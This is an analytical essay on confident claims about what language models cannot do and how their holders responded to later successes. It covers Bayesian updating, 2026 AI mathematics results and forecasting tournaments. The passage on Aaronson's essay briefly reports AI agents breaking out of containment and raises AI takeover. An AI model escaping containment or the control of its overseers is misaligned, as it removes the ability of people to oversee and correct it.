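# Why confident beliefs about the limits of language models resist evidence

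## What does it mean to say that language models cannot do something, and to resist evidence about it?

A limit claim is a statement that language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, cannot do something now, will not be able to do it by some date, or will never be able to do it. Researchers, journalists and ordinary users have made many such claims since 2020, and models have since done a good number of the things they described. Some of the people who made the claims then changed their minds. Others kept a similar belief, and their critics accuse them of ignoring the evidence. Whether the accusation is fair depends on what the person claimed and how much the evidence should have counted against it.

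In a well-known case, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language (in practice, on text) cannot learn meaning. In an appendix, they prompted GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019, five times with the words "Three plus five equals", and it never produced eight. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model). Two months before their paper appeared in July 2020, OpenAI had published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3. After a few worked examples, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right and 80.2% of three-digit ones. In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (February 2026), Bender restated the main argument of 2020, that a learner with access only to form learns only patterns in form,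 but did not mention the arithmetic in her summary.

The prediction about arithmetic failed, but the thesis about meaning is a different claim, and GPT-3's correct sums may not count against it. So the case can look like stubbornness or consistency, depending on which claim a critic has in mind.

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the list and repeats. Developers usually train the model further to answer questions, reason at length and use tools; Bender and Koller's "pure" models lack that further training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) describes it as a pairing of datasets with an evaluation metric.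 Nobody can test a model on every input it will receive, so its benchmark score stands in for its performance on the rest. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how people often go further and treat a good score as evidence of some broader capability.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They use quotation marks because they do not assume that models have intentions. On their account, the model is only the underlying function, and the prompt, the rule for picking tokens and the software that cuts text into tokens are all test conditions. Failure under one set of conditions therefore does not show that a model cannot do the task. GPT-3, for instance, did better at arithmetic when its prompt included worked examples.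 *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes the same point with the word "strawberry", which may reach a model as "str", "aw" and "berry". If a model makes mistakes about the letters in that word, the problem is closer to one of perception than one of reasoning.

### Four kinds of limit claim

The most modest kind of claim is that today's models fail at some task. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported an example from the researcher Nouha Dziri, whose team asked GPT-4 to multiply in early 2023. GPT-4 got 59% of products of three-digit numbers right and 4% of products of four-digit numbers. Such a claim applies only to the models of its time, even if the speaker doesn't say so, and it can become outdated without anyone having made a mistake. Scores on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, show how fast this can happen. According to the essay *Summits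 and Goalposts*, the best models scored about 5% on the first version when it came out in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024. On the third version, which came out in March 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% that spring, but both models now have successors. The relevant evidence for or against a claim of present failure is a new test of the best current model, under conditions that give it a fair chance.

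A dated claim is a prediction that models will not do something by a certain time. For example, someone might have said in January 2020 that no language model would reliably add three-digit numbers before 2025. Such a claim can be checked once the date passes, and until then the trend in scores is the main evidence. But the wording has to be exact. GPT-3 had refuted this claim by May 2020 if "reliably" meant three times out of four, but not if it meant 99 times out of 100. Forecasters use rules called resolution criteria to fix such details in advance, but most casual predictions have none.

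A design claim is stronger, since it means that no model built this way can do the thing, however large it grows. Cheng (2025), in *Why Cannot Large Language Models Ever Make True Correct Reasoning?*, holds that language models "can never have the true reasoning ability", because of essential limitations. One clear success by a model of that design would refute such a claim, but even many failures support it only weakly, since the next model may succeed. The essay *What can LLMs never do?* lists things that leading models failed at when it appeared, such as sudoku. It also includes the reversal curse, in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A. Concluding "never" from those failures requires a further premise, that the design itself causes them and that they would persist with more data, a larger model or a better prompt.

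Bender and Koller do offer such a premise. They argue that certain tasks are impossible because something is missing from the training data. They imagine a model that has read all the well-formed Java code on the website GitHub, but has never seen what any program does when it runs. They say it could not execute a program, because nothing in the code shows how. But they grant that real code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that pair an input with the expected output, and that a learner able to recognise these would have partial access to meaning. This exception extends to ordinary text, which is full of sums with their answers next to them. In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) concludes from the success of language models at addition that nobody understands well any barriers there may be to learning about the world from text. He thinks Bender and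 Koller did not allow enough for a learner that favours simple explanations, and so finds the rule behind the examples.

People can also disagree about which systems count. Bender and Koller say that their thesis does not cover models trained on tasks other than predicting text. That excludes most products on sale in 2026, so a success by one of them does not count against their claim. GPT-3 is harder to exclude because it was trained only to predict text. A defender could still say that the worked examples in the prompt gave it something beyond form, since Bender and Koller allow that such cues might, but GPT-3 showed significant arithmetic ability even without examples.

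The last kind of claim accepts that models do the task but denies that they really understand it. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. Given these definitions and training data that contain no intents, it follows that models do not understand, however well they score on tests. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, makes this point against later papers that cite Bender and Koller as if they had measured how particular models perform. More recently, De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that gives humans insight, and so deny that even the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as one.

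Still, Bender and Koller made a prediction that behaviour could refute, which people who claim only that models lack understanding need not do. The philosopher John Searle had imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Bender and Koller thought a system trained only on form could not perform that well, and wrote that it "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". In their story, a very clever octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate one of two English speakers. It manages small talk, but has nothing useful to offer when the other speaker, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks.

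Their remarks on translation show how a claim about what models cannot do can stop predicting their failures. They wrote that if models trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as models trained on matched pairs, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. In the next sentence they offered another interpretation, that perhaps accurate translation does not require understanding. A reasonable person could give either response, but someone who gives the second after every success ends up with a claim that no test score could count against. The claim may still be true, and it may matter a good deal for how people should regard these systems, but it doesn't help predict what the next model will fail at.

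Evidence other than scores might bear on whether a model understands. Harding and Sharadin allow a test to set conditions on a model's internal workings as well as its answers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a guest on Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), wants to adapt the methods that psychologists use on babies and animals, which also cannot simply be asked what they understand. These methods help only if the two sides agree on what understanding would look like, and often they do not. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that critics judge models by requirements, such as "grounded meaning", that come from the critics' own theories of language. Experiments alone will not settle that disagreement, because it is about a definition.

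One sentence can be read as two of these claims. In a November lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". If she meant that models are correct about as often as someone guessing would be, GPT-3's addition scores show that she was wrong, because a guesser would almost never get the sum of two two-digit numbers right. But if she meant that nothing in the training is designed to make the output true, the scores are barely relevant.

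### Belief revision and resistance

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief, gives a way to say how far a result ought to move someone. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose that in early 2020 a linguist is 90% sure that no pure language model can learn to add, which is odds of 9 to 1. She also thinks that a result like GPT-3's would be ten times as likely if she is wrong as if she is right. Then she sees the result:

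9 × 1/10 = 0.9

Odds of 0.9 to 1 are a probability of about 47%. She should now think the claim slightly more likely false than true.

A person resists evidence when they change their belief less than their own prior and likelihoods require. If the linguist ends at 80%, she has resisted the evidence, even though her belief changed. The likelihoods have to be the ones she held before the result came in. Otherwise she could decide afterwards that she would have expected the result, and no one could ever show that she had resisted it. The definition only holds people to their own standards, so someone can start from an unreasonable prior, update correctly, and still be badly wrong. It applies in the same way to someone who expects rapid progress and dismisses a failure.

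An unchanged belief does not by itself prove resistance. A second linguist, also at 9 to 1, suspects that the test questions leaked into the training data. She gives a high score a probability of 0.8 if the limit is real and 0.9 if it is not. A high score therefore lowers her odds from 9 to 8, and her confidence from 90% to 89%. She has updated correctly, even though her belief seems unchanged from outside. Similarly, a man who starts at 999 to 1 and accepts the full ratio of one tenth ends at about 100 to 1, which is still 99%. His initial certainty may be questionable, but that is an objection to his prior, not to how he updated. And if a person's claim concerns understanding and makes no prediction about scores, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a high score should not change their confidence.

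Outsiders rarely know any of these numbers, and often they do not even have the claim right. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a post of May 2026, Bender objects to the common report that she calls AI a "stochastic parrot". She rejects "AI" as a name for the technology, and the paper she and her co-authors wrote, which the phrase comes from, was about ever larger language models. A change of mind also reveals little about whether someone resisted evidence. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini looked back at his talks from about 2018 to 2021, in which he had treated language models as toys with no practical use, and wrote, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind." He says he kept the old view through GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM, a much larger model that could explain jokes. Without knowing his odds at the time, nobody can tell whether each of those models justified only a small change in his view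 or whether he should have changed his mind years sooner.

There are several reasons why someone might still believe that language models cannot do something after a model has done it. One is motivated reasoning, in which the wish to reach a conclusion affects how a person seeks, judges or remembers evidence. Another is ordinary error, which requires no such wish. A person may never hear of the result, judge all models by a weak one she tried a year ago, or misremember what she predicted.

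The remaining family is reasonable discounting of weak evidence, which is not resistance by the definition above. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists several weaknesses in the evidence: benchmarks that models exhaust within months, developers who tune their systems to the test, test questions that turn up in training data, and doubt about what even a clean test measures. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), researchers at the organisation behind ARC-AGI judge that a new form of overfitting, in which models fit the format of the test, helps them solve the ARC-AGI puzzles, though the researchers cannot say by how much. They still claim that a gap between people and machines remains, but say it will be closed when nobody can devise a task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

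## Which confident claims about limits failed, and what did their holders say next?

A person whose claim about a limit has failed can respond in four ways. In a reversal, they say they were wrong. In a narrowing, they give up the part that failed and keep the rest. In a reinterpretation, they accept that the machine did the task but say the task does not require the ability they had in mind. The fourth response is silence, in which they keep defending the broader view and leave out the failed prediction, as Bender did with arithmetic in her 2026 lecture. Any of these can be reasonable, because people often find out what a task requires only when a machine does it, and a prediction can fail for reasons that do not refute the theory behind it.

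### Chess

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He observed that no program could yet play even amateur chess, although Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and lost. His critics were delighted, and he answered that he had described the programs of 1965 and had never said that computers could not learn to play well. He was right about the wording, since he had described only how programs played at the time, but that description was now out of date. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Dreyfus added that chess is a closed world in which calculation is enough, and that computers still did badly wherever someone has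 to judge what is relevant.

Douglas Hofstadter made a bolder claim in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He argued that programs that strong would "not be exclusively chess players", because they would need general intelligence, and that they might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. He called this speculation and gave no odds. Deep Blue refuted it by beating Kasparov, although it could only play chess. In February 1996, after Kasparov lost a game to an earlier version of the machine, Hofstadter had already told the New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought", and said he now realised that it didn't.

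This reinterpretation was probably correct, and it left Hofstadter's wider view of machines unchanged for a long time. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3 was "cluelessly clueless", because it gave a date for the second time the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt. A year later, in an interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he said it was traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He now thought that machines might soon eclipse people. He had given two of the four responses, 27 years apart, and only the second changed what he expected of future machines.

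### Common sense and grammar

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published examples of GPT-3's failures in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. One was a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis concluded that the model was not a reliable interpreter of the world. Newer models soon got many of these examples right. The blogger Scott Alexander reran some of them in June 2022 and argued that larger models would fix most such errors.

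Mind Matters News' *Tech writer accuses AI skeptics of offering “phony comfort”* (2024) quotes Marcus's answer of December 2024. He granted that models could now handle the specific examples, "which are now presumably in the training set", but said that none of the general weaknesses in causality and in physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning had been "remotely robustly solved".

That narrows the claim, and the distinction behind it is sound. A model that has seen a question and its answer may fail on a fresh question of the same kind, so passing the old examples shows little about the whole class. But anyone who claims that a class of problems is hard for models must also expect them to fail on fresh examples at some rate. Marcus did not name a rate, and "robustly" can mean anything from "usually" to "without a single silly mistake". Of his four areas, mathematical reasoning has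 had the most dramatic later results.

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text was "never going to learn about this". Within about a year, ChatGPT users were posting correct answers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cited the episode in *Situational Awareness* (2024) as a case in which the next model proved a confident sceptic wrong. Models also handle the same question about trays, carts and moving trains, so exposure to LeCun's own explanation of the table example would not fully account for their success.

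On Fridman's podcast again in March 2024, LeCun listed understanding of the physical world among the things that language models lack. He acted on that broad view in late 2025, when he left Meta to found a company that builds systems of a different design. The broad view may be right, since a model can describe what happens to the object on the table and still be useless at controlling a robot that has to pick it up. But LeCun's specific example of something that no amount of text could teach turned out to be a bad one, and he does not seem to have said so publicly.

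In March 2023, the linguist Noam Chomsky wrote *The False Promise of ChatGPT* for the New York Times with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull. They claimed that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious", but they hedged their best-known example. They wrote that a system "may well predict" that "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that John won't talk to people, when it actually means that other people can't reason with him. Within days, readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT and posted correct paraphrases.

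The essay also claimed that such programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility", and experiments could test this claim more carefully. Kallini and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, trained small GPT-2-type models on English and on artificial languages that no human community could speak, some with shuffled words and some with grammar rules that depend on counting words. The models learned English more readily, which counts against "equal facility". But they also learned something of the impossible languages, so the result doesn't count against every version of Chomsky's view.

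Chomsky has made almost no later statements. He had a stroke in June 2023, and his wife told reporters a year later that he had great difficulty speaking. When people stop commenting on their old predictions, illness may be the reason.

### Mathematics, from March 2025 to November 2026

Mathematics gives the fullest record, because several people stated their views in advance and the results are unusually hard to dispute. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models for failing to multiply consistently. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. People then argued about whether models would go on to do mathematical research.

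Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had put money on a slow answer. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu in March 2025 that by 2030 no AI model would be able to produce, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt himself would be the judge. He stood to win $250 or lose $750, so the bet was worth taking only if he gave Besiroglu's side a chance below 25%:

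250 × (1 − p) > 750 × p, which holds when p < 0.25

That makes it one of the few claims about limits in this area that include a number. Litt also said at the time that it was "quite likely" AI would be involved in such a paper by then.

In a podcast of 17 July 2025, transcribed by Singju Post, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said that "world class mathematicians" that were "AI based" would likely emerge within a year. He reasoned that mathematics and programming have smaller, more restricted languages than human speech, and that a system with electricity can practise them without real-world data or sensors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd quotes only those two words, and Schmidt made other large predictions in the same interview, so it is hard to tell how much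 Marcus meant to dismiss. The phrase suggests that he thought the forecast very unlikely, but it doesn't give a probability.

Schmidt's year ended in July 2026. On 21 July Fortune (2026) reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about when one polynomial map can be undone by another. On 1 August OpenAI announced significant results on ten open problems.

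Litt conceded a few days later, although more than three years remained and no AI paper had met the terms, because he now expected one very soon. He told Be Giant that he had been wrong about the timeline and about what was holding the models back. In 2025 the models knew far more mathematics than any person yet did no important work, so he inferred that they lacked some necessary abilities. Some of these turned out to be easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models could use their other strengths instead. He had also wrongly assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. In August he put the models' good work at "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do".

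On that description, Schmidt's forecast was roughly right if a world-class mathematician is someone who settles famous problems, and premature, though not a fantasy, if the term means someone who can do the whole job.

In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Institute had offered a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the solution showed that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) put the computing cost at $15 million or more and noted a dispute over how much credit earlier researchers were due.

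Aaronson's essay is the most emphatic reversal of the year. He wrote that twenty years earlier, he and even his most sceptical colleagues would have called AI taking over the world a distant fantasy, and would have said that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium problems. Both had now happened, so he changed his mind. He wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about advanced AI for decades, "was *right*" about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes "and you and I were *wrong*". He also described a "shell game" in which people deny that AI will do something, see it done, say that nobody ever denied it and name the next thing as the real test. This matches the usual complaint about moved goalposts, but he didn't name anyone who had done it, so his description can't show how common it is.

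On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the inputs at which the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero all have real part 1/2, apart from a well-understood family. If so, the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by more than a fixed multiple of √x × log x, a far tighter bound than mathematicians had been able to prove.

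Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, explains that he wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. It ran to 17 million lines. The next day the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they set out four checks:

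- Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, which rules out a proof of some easier sentence that merely looks like the hypothesis.
- Several separate programs, in different programming languages, checked the raw proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

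In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Rubinstein (2026) reports that he ran his own check at the University of Waterloo and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. So nobody could suspect, as people do with benchmark scores, that the grader was lenient or that the answer had leaked, since there was no existing answer to leak.

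### Marcus's reply to the Riemann proof

Marcus responded two days after the announcement. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and then gave several reasons why it meant less than many people thought.

Marcus first objected to claims on social media that AI had solved the problem alone. He said that an exceptionally talented mathematician had steered the work for months and that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it without that mathematician. There is good evidence of this guidance. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he guided the pair to the setting in which the main ideas came together. Anthropic had also reported in August that Claude failed when asked to resolve the hypothesis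 and instead improved a related result.

But Alpöge also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and his announcement gives a timeline of about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. Marcus's stronger statement, that current AI could not have done it alone, is a new claim about limits. Claude's failure in August supports it slightly, though models and methods had three months to improve. Litt had already written the distinction between helping and working alone into his bet, so sceptics did not invent it as an excuse in November. Marcus, however, did not raise it when he commented on OpenAI's mathematics in October.

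He next questioned the value of the proof, which came to 250,000 pages. He called it "hardly elegant" and said he had not heard of any new techniques or concepts in it. In the announcement, however, Alpöge describes "simple, new, Fourier-analytic ideas" and a surprising construction that Claude suggested. The complaint about length was fair at the time. Rubinstein wrote a human-readable guide with the help of three AI systems, but its second version still left thirteen hypotheses unproved. A shortened Lean proof appeared on 25 November.

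A proof can refute the claim that no machine would help find it, even if the proof is ugly and useless. People argued separately about usefulness in October, after OpenAI released 372 papers at once. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some.

Marcus gave the most weight to formal verification. The work relied, he wrote, on Lean and on Mathlib, which holds over two million lines of mathematics that people had built up over years. No such resource exists in biology, business or robotics, where answers are also much harder to check. He had already made this point on 7 October in Marcus (2026), *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, where he said that OpenAI's system could be a real step towards general intelligence or "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data"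 with "no generality whatsoever", and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to know. In November he also linked to a 2024 post in which, by his summary, he had predicted that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other domains.

Marcus's prediction has held up so far, and he deserves credit for it, but it makes his verdict on Schmidt odd. Schmidt had based his forecast on nearly the same premise, that mathematics is a special field in which a machine can improve without data from the world. Since Marcus already believed in 2024 that mathematics was the most promising field for these methods, he had more reason than most to take a forecast about mathematics seriously. His positions don't contradict each other, because "more than elsewhere" would be true even if models had improved slightly at mathematics and not at all at medicine. For the same reason, no one could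 have inferred from his 2024 prediction that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was two years away.

It is also unclear how much Lean contributed to finding the proof. Alpöge writes that he and Claude "also formalized the arguments", which sounds as if the arguments came first. Lean may still have helped earlier if Anthropic used it to train the model, but Alpöge does not discuss that. More fields may also be checkable than Marcus suggests. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested, including improving AI itself.

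Marcus then compared the proof to Deep Blue's win in 1997, when he said a machine did something amazing by brute force, in a special-purpose way that did not generalise to much else. Dreyfus had made the same reply about chess. The comparison fits Lean, which only checks formal arguments, better than it fits Claude. Deep Blue ran on chips designed for chess and could not write text, while Claude belongs to a family of models that people use for software and office work. The comparison can't be ruled out entirely, because it is not known how far the internal model that Alpöge used differed from the public ones. Marcus made the comparison in November, and it was absent from his October remarks.

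Marcus ended the post by noting that Anthropic's share price had barely moved after hours. He also repeated his long-held view that current AI is not reliable enough for many uses or profitable enough to justify the investment. A theorem about prime numbers has little bearing on that view.

Marcus's post does not mention Schmidt. The omission matters because the proof bears differently on the two claims involved. It has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that progress in mathematics will not carry over to fields where answers are hard to check, so Marcus was entitled to keep his confidence in that claim. But if world-class AI mathematics by mid-2026 was a fantasy, a run of results that began with the Jacobian conjecture and reached the Riemann hypothesis within four months would be very surprising. Marcus replied at length about the claim on other fields. Public forecasts had put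 the proof around 2035 only a week earlier, so many others were surprised too, and he could have admitted his surprise with little embarrassment.

### Two benchmarks

Scores on two tests designed to be hard for AI rose sharply over the same period. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues (2025) collected questions from experts in many disciplines, and the best model at the time answered 8% of the full set correctly. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The other test is the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch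 declared the tier saturated.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (November 2026) | 22 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, revised version (September 2026) | 14 months |

The earlier and later scores are not perfectly comparable, because tools such as web search can help with an exam of expert knowledge, and Epoch changed some of the Tier 4 problems between the two dates. Each difference could explain at most part of such large rises.

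Some experts have taken low scores on a new test as evidence of a limit. When Epoch introduced the first FrontierMath problems in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao thought they would "resist AIs for several years at least". By September 2026, Todd reports, the score on FrontierMath overall was 94%. Phan and colleagues, who had built one of the hardest tests in existence, were more careful about what low scores on it implied. In the paper that reported the 8% score, they wrote that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025.

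### The responses side by side

| Who | Claim | Kind and stated confidence | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965 | No program plays even amateur chess | Present failure, stated flatly | He lost to Mac Hack in 1967 | Restated the original wording, then reinterpretation |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | No program that only plays chess will beat everyone | Design claim, labelled a speculation | Deep Blue, 1997 | Reinterpretation in 1996, reversal of his wider view in 2023 |
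| Marcus and Davis, 2020 | GPT-3 is unreliable at everyday reasoning | Present failure, stated flatly | Later models solved the published examples | Narrowing |
| LeCun, 2022 | No text-trained model will learn that objects move with a table | Design claim, "never" | ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered correctly | Apparent silence on the example |
| Chomsky and co-authors, 2023 | Systems may misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" | Design claim, hedged for the example | ChatGPT read it correctly | Nothing that can be interpreted |
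| Litt, March 2025 | No *Annals*-quality papers by AI alone by 2030 | Dated claim, above 75% | OpenAI's results of August 2026 | Reversal before the terms were met |
| Marcus, 2025 | AI mathematicians within a year are "pure fantasy" | Dated claim, no number | Results from July to November 2026 | Reinterpretation, and silence on the forecast |

These headings overlap, and the same person can appear under several. Litt reversed his forecast and in the same interview pointed out how narrow the models' work still was, which is close to what Marcus said in November. Unlike Marcus, Litt first said which of his expectations had failed. Reinterpretation goes further in De Toffoli and Duede's definition of proof than in any of these cases.

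Litt and Aaronson could also each point to a test they had accepted earlier, Litt in a public bet and Aaronson in a remark he remembered people making twenty years before. When the results came in, they had little room to argue about what would have counted. Two cases don't establish a pattern, and people who are willing to change their minds may also be more willing to name a test.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

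The table does not show that confident claims about limits nearly always fail, because every claim in it was chosen for having failed. Suppose critics' lists contain twenty famous claims that failed. The failure rate would be 80% if sceptics had made 25 such claims, but could be as low as 1% if they had made 2,000. Nobody has counted how many they made, and claims that held up attract little attention. Marcus's 2024 prediction about verifiable domains, for example, is far less famous than the two words he used about Schmidt.

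The record of what people said next is skewed toward those who publicly admitted they were wrong, such as a mathematician who gets interviewed after conceding a bet early. People who quietly stop making a claim leave nothing to quote. Marcus writes about AI constantly, so more of his reasoning is available to examine than anyone else's, including the weak parts. Vague claims are missing from the record because they never clearly fail.

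AI successes can also be a selected sample. Models attempt many open problems, and the ones they solve become news, so a list of solved problems might only show that some famous ones were easier than they looked. Yudkowsky grants that this was a reasonable worry about the earlier results, but he thinks it does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one to watch. Measuring how often claims about limits fail likewise requires a list made before the results are known, which gives each claim a date and a probability and includes the dull claims.

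## How far did forecasters underestimate progress, and how quickly do they revise?

The organisers of forecasting panels choose questions before anyone knows the answers, ask every participant for a number, and keep the dull questions on record along with the famous ones. Most panels expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, some by decades, although one group of forecasters came close.

### The tournament of 2022

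From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The organisers paid for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded other participants.

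By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four were about AI's performance on tests, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three rows below give the probability each group assigned to the scores that language models later reached.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
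|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters often measure such misses with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For the Olympiad the scores are:

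Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Both are close to 1, the worst possible score. Superforecasters usually do far better. They averaged about 0.09 on 16 US Senate races in November 2026, or 0.11 if an undecided race in Alaska went the other way, according to *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) by Good Judgment, the company that certifies many superforecasters.

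One event is weak evidence, however, because things with a probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 tries, and anyone who makes many such forecasts will sometimes look badly wrong. The Olympiad result favours the experts' figure over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right should now be about 79% confident in the experts' figure. If the machines had missed gold, the superforecasters would have scored slightly better, with 0.0005 against the experts' 0.007.

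The other three misses were in the same direction, which strengthens the case, but less than three independent errors would. All four questions depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, so one wrong expectation could have caused all four misses.

The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and the domain experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. The domain experts were more hopeful than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions,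 the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about rare events, which did not occur, or about quantities that move slowly. Expecting little change therefore works well on most questions, and the same habit may have led these forecasters to underestimate AI progress even if they weren't especially reluctant to believe in it.

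### Months of debate

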